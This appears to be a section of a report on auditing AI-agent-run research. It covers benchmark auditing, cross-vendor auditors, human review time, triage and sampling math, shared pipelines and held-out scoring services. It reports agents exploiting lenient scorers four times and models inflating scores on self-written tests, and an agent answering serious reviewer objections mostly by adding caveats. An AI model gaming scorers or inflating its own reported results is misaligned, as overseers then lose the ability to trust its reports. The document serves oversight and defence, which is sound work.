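An experiment can also get a wrong score because the benchmark has faulty answers or tests. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to look for such faults in 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor examined each task's instructions, software environment and grading method, and reported at least one major issue in 25.7% of the tasks. The share ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

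The auditor flagged a major fault in 25.7% of tasks, but some of its flags are wrong. When people reviewed 56 of the major issues, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. The true share could therefore be lower, although the auditor will also have missed some faults.

The best evidence on recall comes from Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents solve by typing commands. Its maintainers had independently fixed 21 problems. The auditor, running on the slightly older Opus 4.6, found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches. On another benchmark, BixBench, the auditor found 62.5% of 24 known problems with a precision of 50.0%. A similar tool from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), using the same language model, found 54.2% with a precision of 38.7%. Nobody knows either tool's false positive rate, because measuring it would require a set of tasks that experts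 had confirmed to be sound.

Giving the auditor logs of agents attempting the tasks changed many of its findings. The share of tasks in which it reported major issues rose by an average of 8.5 percentage points across eight benchmarks. Only about half of the major issues it reported with the logs, on average, had also counted as major without them. Some faults, such as a missing program, become visible only when a task runs. But an auditor that sees an agent fail may also wrongly attribute the failure to the task. Wang and colleagues tested for this and concluded that agents' failures did not explain the extra findings. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%.

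### Whether the auditor should come from another vendor

The audit software in Dong's study will not run if the same vendor is listed for the auditor and for the model that wrote the work, because a model may be too lenient towards output from its own vendor's models or may miss the same errors they do. Such bias seems to exist in some settings. Baumgärtner and Gurevych, for example, used GPT-OSS 20B to grade all their models' answers and suspect that it graded its own too generously.

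Dong's results don't establish that a different vendor makes a better auditor. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the short functions, and eight readings by two other models gave these results:

| Auditor | Rule for flagging | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | Serious objections only | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | Serious objections only | 3.6% | 3.3% |
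| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | Any objection | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | Any objection | 59.1% | 34.0% |

The auditor from the other vendor found far more faults under the first rule, while the auditor from the same vendor found far more under the second. Sonnet apparently objected to many of the faulty functions but didn't rate its objections as serious enough to block the work. The models also ran with different sampling settings, and Sonnet's made its answers vary less from one reading to the next. Dong acknowledges that the comparison is therefore confounded in several ways.

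Haiku audited its own scientific code poorly, with recall 46.9 points below Terra's. This could be due to leniency toward its own work or to Haiku being a small model. On the data tables, it flagged 67 of the 140 clean ones, compared with Terra's 4, and in at least 48 cases it misstated the file's contents, such as the number of rows. Haiku hadn't written those tables, so favouring its own work can't explain these errors. Ability also seems to matter between OpenAI's own models. With four readings each, GPT-6 Astra's recall on the faulty functions was 11.5 points higher than Terra's, at almost the same false positive rate.

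In a benchmark reported by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra judged the integrity of 135 agent-written papers. Only 21 passed, and OpenAI's agents had written 17 of those. To check for bias, the researchers had a model from another vendor judge 30 of the papers. It ranked the vendors in the same order, which suggests that OpenAI's lead wasn't only due to a biased judge. But it passed twice as many papers, so the pass rate depends heavily on which model is judging. Thirty papers are too few to measure a modest bias, and the second judge also ran in different software.

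Using another vendor's model as the auditor is still a sensible default, since it usually costs little and removes one possible source of bias. But a lab shouldn't choose a weak auditor over a much better one just because the weak one comes from another vendor. The lab can compare auditors by planting known faults in some copies of its own experiments, leaving matched copies sound, and measuring each auditor's recall and false positives. To isolate the effect of the vendor, researchers would need to take similarly able models from two vendors, have each audit its own work and the other's, and compare them at the same false positive rate.

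Adding more auditors has limits too. After forty readings by six auditor set-ups, 32 of Dong's 110 faulty functions had never received a serious flag. Two language models judged that in 25 of the 32, the task description didn't specify what the function should do in the case the hidden tests checked. An auditor from any vendor would struggle to find those faults without a clearer description.

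## How much human review the checks take

Most of the checks described so far end with a person reading something, such as a flagged line of code or an unfamiliar web address in a trace. Few studies have measured how long this review takes or how many faults it finds.

### What reviewers found in an hour

The most direct measurement is the one-hour test mentioned earlier, in which Queen and colleagues asked eight machine-learning researchers to find the errors in a paper about DiscoveryAgent's protein work. The paper contained 36 planted errors, which remained from 75 proposed by language models after the team discarded the easy ones, the duplicates and those that reviewers were very unlikely to find in an hour. The reviewers timed themselves.

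| | Paper and code only | Paper, code, full records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 4 |
| Problems reported per reviewer | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
| Planted errors found per reviewer | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The reviewers with only the paper and code found one planted error between them in four hours of work. Those with an audit agent did much better, but each found only about a tenth of the errors. If all the errors were equally hard to spot and the reviewers worked independently, it would take about seven reviewers with the agent to find half the errors and 23 to find 90%. Some errors are harder to spot than others, so the real numbers would probably be higher.

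With four reviewers in each group, one unusually good reviewer could change the averages considerably. The code-only group also could not use AI tools, though it could search by keyword. A third group with an ordinary coding agent but no extra records would show how much of the gap came from AI help and how much from the records.

The planted errors were misreported results, so a reviewer could find them by comparing the paper with the code and logs. This comparison can miss a natural leak, because the paper may report exactly what the code produced. The figure of 3.50 therefore doesn't estimate how many leaks a person can find in an hour.

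### How long a careful review takes

Experts can need much longer than an hour. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. Such grading takes an expert days, which is why the team studied only two papers. The graders had already spent months on the same questions, so a newcomer would probably need longer or notice less. At least nine people also helped analyse the agents' logs, though the study had only five runs.

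Ordinary peer reviewers rarely do this much work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, including reviews by language models. One was impressed that an AI reviewer had looked at the code, and admitted not doing so regularly because it would take too much time. The scientists' comments also describe a check of the code that confirmed an AI reviewer's claim of data leakage in a paper.

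AI tools may shorten the work. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) estimates that they cut researcher time on its reproduction case studies by a factor of four to six, for a total of about $34 in model usage. The remaining time includes reviewing the generated code and fixing its mistakes. The researchers treat the speedup as a rough estimate because they estimated the time without AI from memory and ran no controlled comparison. They were also reproducing results, which is a different task from finding leaks.

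### How much research agents produce

A research group can now generate more agent-run research than it can read. In the 800 runs that Fei and colleagues studied, the agents made 73,000 tool calls. A person who spent ten seconds on each call would need about 200 hours to look at them all. The researchers considered it too expensive to label every run by hand, so three experts labelled a sample of 50 and an AI judge handled the full set. On those 50 runs, the judge found 80.7% of the failures the experts identified, while a single model call that saw only the transcript found 63.5%.

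Automated research can cost less than reviewing it. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system that worked on fourteen problems in six days for about $180 in model usage, or $13 per problem. If a reviewer's time costs $50 an hour, one hour of checking costs almost four times as much as the average problem. The $180 excludes the time Ganesan spent choosing the questions, writing the programs that scored the answers and rechecking every result.

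AI companies are also handing more of their research to AI. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. "Leading" means that the model completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work without understanding it. They also found that in major open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while the number of human review comments per line had fallen.

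These figures come from individual projects and one company, so adding them up wouldn't give a total for the field. But they show why an auditor may face hundreds of experiments at once.

### Reading only the flagged experiments

Triage can save time by having an automated detector check every experiment and people read only the ones it flags. Suppose a lab has 1,000 experiments and 7.3% of them have leakage, the rate Shen and colleagues found in the repositories they could audit (7 of 96). Suppose also that the detector has a recall of 83% and a false positive rate of 22%, like Luo and colleagues' leakage classifier when it had the trace and code.

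- Of the 73 leaky experiments, the detector flags 61 and misses 12.
- Of the 927 sound experiments, it flags 204.
- It flags 265 in total, and 61/265, or 23%, really are leaky.

If a person needs an hour for each flag, the review takes 265 hours. Reading all 1,000 experiments at the same speed would take 1,000 hours. Reviewing only the flagged experiments therefore takes 4.3 hours for each leak found, compared with 13.7 for reading everything, but it leaves 12 leaky experiments among the 735 that nobody reads. The leak rate among those 735 is 1.7%, compared with 7.3% across all 1,000.

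The calculation combines a leak rate from one research system's repositories with detector rates from two other systems and many hand-inserted leaks. The detector might do worse on natural leaks. The leak rate is also uncertain, since 7 cases in 96 give a 95% interval of about 3% to 14%. This table shows the effect of changing one rate at a time.

| Assumption | Leaks caught | Leaks missed | False alarms | Hours at one per flag | Precision |
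|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rates | 61 | 12 | 204 | 265 | 23% |
| Leak rate 3% | 25 | 5 | 213 | 238 | 10% |
| Leak rate 14% | 116 | 24 | 189 | 305 | 38% |
| Recall 60% | 44 | 29 | 204 | 248 | 18% |
| False positive rate 5% | 61 | 12 | 46 | 107 | 57% |
| False positive rate 30% | 61 | 12 | 278 | 339 | 18% |

Because most of the experiments are sound, the workload depends mainly on the false positive rate. Cutting that rate from 22% to 5% saves 158 hours of review without missing any more leaks. A drop in recall is more dangerous because it slightly reduces the workload, so a lab could easily mistake a worse detector for a cleaner set of experiments.

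The assumed hour per flag matters as much as any of the rates. A flag that points to a line of code might take ten minutes to check. If each flag took two working days, 265 flags would take 4,240 hours, or more than two years of one person's work. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer always reaches the right verdict, which seems optimistic given how few planted errors Queen and colleagues' reviewers found.

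Experiments with missing files, like the 92 repositories that Shen and colleagues couldn't audit, need a separate rule. A lab could refuse the results until the agent supplies the files. Enforcing this rule takes almost no reviewer time.

### Auditing a random sample

Triage can miss a whole category of leaks without anybody noticing. Auditing a random sample of experiments, whether or not the detector flagged them, gives the lab an independent check on the triage.

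If a share *p* of experiments are flawed, the chance that *n* random audits all land on sound ones is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95% chance of meeting at least one flawed experiment, the auditor needs this to be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*)

| Share of experiments that are flawed | Random audits for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 25% | 11 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 7.3% | 40 |
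| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula assumes an unlimited supply of experiments, so it slightly overstates how many audits a fixed batch needs. If exactly 10 of 1,000 experiments are flawed, 258 audits are enough.

It also assumes that an audit always recognises a flaw. If it recognises only 83% of them, the auditor should replace *p* with 0.83*p*, which raises the number from 40 to 48 at a 7.3% leak rate. The sample also has to come from the whole batch, because forty experiments that all use one agent's code may share the same strengths, and auditing them may reveal nothing about the other experiments.

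Bodkin and colleagues use the same calculation for their proposed comprehension audits, in which independent auditors ask the people responsible for a piece of research to explain it without help from AI. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 random audits per quarter would give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Each meeting could last up to about 90 minutes, plus the auditors' preparation, and could cover a project with hundreds of agent runs. The audits are meant to detect a general loss of understanding, and a team can understand its experiment and still overlook a leak.

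Random audits are good for checking whether a lab has a widespread problem, but less good for measuring its size. If 3 of 40 audited experiments are flawed, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 2% to 20%. Checking for leaks the detector missed takes even more work. If 1.7% of unflagged experiments have a leak, an auditor would need to check about 175 of them at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

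### Why sampling can't clear an important claim

Suppose a hospital wants to use the readmission model, which is one of the 1,000 experiments. A random sample of 40 has a 4% chance of including it. If all 40 audited experiments are sound, the auditor can be 95% confident that at most about 7% of the batch is flawed. That still allows roughly 70 flawed experiments, and the readmission model could be one of them.

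The model is also unlikely to be typical of the batch, because people tend to pick the experiments with the best scores, and leakage raises scores. If half of the 73 leaky experiments are among the 100 with the highest scores, more than a third of those 100 are leaky. A leak rate from a random sample would then badly understate the risk for the results people want to use, so an important claim needs its own audit.

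### Auditing shared code once

A lab can avoid much of the repeated review by making its agents use the same code to load, split, preprocess and score the data. The auditor can then check that code once instead of separately for each experiment.

A flaw in shared code affects every experiment that uses it. Suppose 1,000 experiments each have their own code and a 7.3% chance of a leak. If the leaks are independent, usually between 57 and 89 of the experiments will have one. If all 1,000 use one pipeline with the same 7.3% chance of a leak, the average is still 73, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. A leak would mean correcting the pipeline and rerunning everything. In the civil-war studies, a leak spread this way on a small scale when two papers used a flawed data file that another team had released.

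The shared pipeline therefore deserves a much more thorough audit than any single experiment. Forty hours would be enough to trace the data by hand, shuffle the labels, plant some known leaks and have a second person repeat the main checks. Spread over 1,000 experiments, that is only 2.4 minutes each. The audit also reduces the number of flags, because if the detector flags a harmless line in the shared code, a reviewer can clear it once for all the experiments.

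The audit applies only to the version of the code the auditor checked. The lab should record that version's identifier and have a program confirm that each experiment used it. If an agent changes the code, its experiment needs its own audit. If the lab changes the code, the auditor has to review the changes and anything that depends on them.

It is safer still if the agents can't edit the code at all. Ganesan's system can rewrite its own prompts and tools, but it can't write to the part that contains the scoring programs and hidden test data.

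A pipeline audit covers only what is in the pipeline, so an agent can still feed the pipeline an illegitimate feature or tune its new method more than the baseline.

### Keeping the test labels on a separate scoring service

The lab can also store the test labels on a computer that the agents can't read. An agent submits its predictions to that computer, which compares them with the labels and returns either a score or only whether the new version beat the old one. The agent then can't train directly on the test labels or use them directly to choose features, so the auditor has fewer steps to trace in each experiment.

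Srivastava and colleagues provide some evidence for separate scoring. In their benchmark, models built business agents and improved them using tests the models wrote themselves. Over 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, scores on the model's own tests rose by an average of 16.9 points, while scores on the hidden test rose by only 3.2. The comparison leaves out eight builds that scored nearly perfectly on the model's own tests from the start and so had little room to improve.

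The models' own tests were often small and easy, with a median of 7.5 examples across all the models studied, so the gap between the self-assigned and hidden scores doesn't measure leakage. The self-assigned scores still carried some information, since when both scores changed, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11. But in 6 of the 24 improvement steps, the model's own score rose while the hidden score stayed the same, and a lab that relied on the models' own scores would have counted these steps as progress.

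Agents can also exploit a scorer they can read. Ganesan reports that they did this four times with lenient scorers, usually within one round of work.

A separate service doesn't prevent contamination from the web or pretraining, and it will still reward a model that relies on a confound or an illegitimate feature. It should limit the number of submissions and give only yes-or-no answers, as in Bertran and colleagues' experiments, so that an agent can't pick the luckiest of hundreds of versions.

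### Estimating the effect before a full rerun

Some real errors are too small to affect the conclusion, and the auditor can often tell without retraining the model. Suppose 1% of test rows are duplicates of training rows and the model is wrong on 20% of new cases. Even if it gets every duplicate right, its measured error will be 0.99 × 20%, or 19.8%, so the duplicates add at most 0.2 percentage points to its accuracy. They can't explain a six-point improvement over a baseline, though they could explain most of a 0.3-point one.

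The auditor can also drop the suspicious rows and rescore the existing predictions. Queen and colleagues did something similar in a study that used DiscoveryAgent to identify nearby galaxies. They retrained the chosen models on new data, but 26.7% of the new test galaxies had also been in the data used to develop the models. When they removed these galaxies, performance hardly changed and the models ranked in the same order. A check like this takes minutes and is better evidence than an argument that the overlap probably didn't matter.

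When the auditor needs to retrain, a small version of the experiment may be enough to show the direction of the effect. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes that an AI reviewer run such tests with little data and short training before people get involved. The reviewer would see the code and a description of the method but not the reported results, so it couldn't copy the expected numbers. Small tests are noisy, and several kinds of leakage inflate scores more when there are fewer rows. A large effect in a small test therefore justifies running the full experiment, but it shouldn't be used to estimate how much the original score was inflated.

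An unusually large improvement can also be a reason for human review. Ganesan's system can propose changes to its own tools or instructions, and the software holds a change for review if it raises the score by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same rule could send surprisingly good experiments to an auditor, but it wouldn't catch a leak that raises the score by 0.02.

### Saving full reviews for results that others will use

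A lab can't give every experiment the days of expert attention that Kirgis and colleagues' graders gave two papers, but it can reserve that effort for results that other people will build on. *The Last Human-Written Paper* suggests ranking claims partly by how many other claims depend on them. If 30 later experiments start from one training method, an error in the original comparison could waste the work on all 30.

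The lab should repeat this ranking as work continues, because an unimportant result may become important months later. It can require a person to review an experiment in full before anyone uses it as the basis for another project, a publication or a medical decision.

For the batch of 1,000 experiments, a plan might look like this. The hours are assumptions, with a full review taking two eight-hour days.

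| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| One audit of the shared pipeline | 40 |
| 265 flagged experiments, one hour each | 265 |
| 40 experiments chosen at random, one hour each | 40 |
| Full review of the 20 most important results | 320 |
| **Total** | **665** |

The total is two-thirds of the time needed to spend an hour reading each result, and almost half of it goes to the 20 results that matter most. Clearing repeated false alarms in the shared pipeline and estimating effects before reading further would reduce the 265 hours. But if the lab has 100 important results instead of 20, reviewing them alone will take 1,600 hours, and the lab will have to hire more reviewers or run fewer experiments.

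### What computers can check and what people have to judge

As the number of experiments grows, many checks need only more computing power. A program can compare file hashes, look for shared rows, scan code, shuffle labels and search traces for 1,000 experiments overnight if the models are small. Checks with language models can also be cheap. *FactReview* (2026), a system that checks papers' claims partly by running their code, reports a cost of $0.54 per paper for analysing the code and coordinating the runs, or $540 for 1,000 papers. Retraining a large model could cost far more.

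Several of these checks produce a question that a person has to answer:

| Problem | What a computer can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent rows | Find identifiers that occur on both sides of the split | Whether the relevant group is a patient, a family or a hospital |
| Illegitimate features | Test how well each column predicts the label alone | Whether the value would be available when the model is used |
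| Unfair comparisons | List every setting that differs between the arms | Which differences are part of the method |
| Distribution mismatch | Compare the test data with newer data | Which cases the claim is supposed to cover |
| Forbidden downloads | Search the trace for files and addresses | Whether a match is a real leak |

The last row can take a lot of time by itself, as with the 348 harmless matches in the AppSci-Bench scan.

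Treude, Poskitt and Hoda (2026) argue in *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI* that reviewers should spend less effort on the writing and more on the code and data. They point out that language models have made it easy to produce a polished paper, but checking whether the methods and analyses are sound still takes human expertise. This is a position paper rather than a measurement, but some examples support its argument.

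In a genetics study by Queen and colleagues, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, which are related genes that arose when an older gene was duplicated. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as paralogs. The code ran normally, but the groups made no biological sense, which undermined that round's conclusion. A later audit found the mistake. A data-flow scanner would have missed it because the error was in what the code took the gene names to mean.

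Automated checks can also all miss the same error. In three of Ganesan's runs, agents chose the problem and wrote the scoring program without human help. Other software tested each scoring program on cases with known answers, an agent tried to trick it, and another agent checked the final result without seeing the scoring program. None of these checks caught that one score pointed in the wrong direction. A person who knew whether a higher or lower number was better might have noticed quickly.

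Language models can find some of the same problems as experts and still fail to recognise which ones matter. One agent in Kirgis and colleagues' study claimed to control a language model's personality traits, such as cheerfulness. It trained the model on text typical of each trait and measured success by counting words typical of that trait. The expert who graded the paper objected that this measure might be circular and that the agent seemed to have picked the traits by hand. The agent's own AI reviewer had raised similar concerns but mixed them in with many minor ones, and the agent responded mostly by adding caveats. In the two main runs, the agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance but mostly returned a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. The researchers suggest that better-calibrated verdicts might have led the agents to change their approach.
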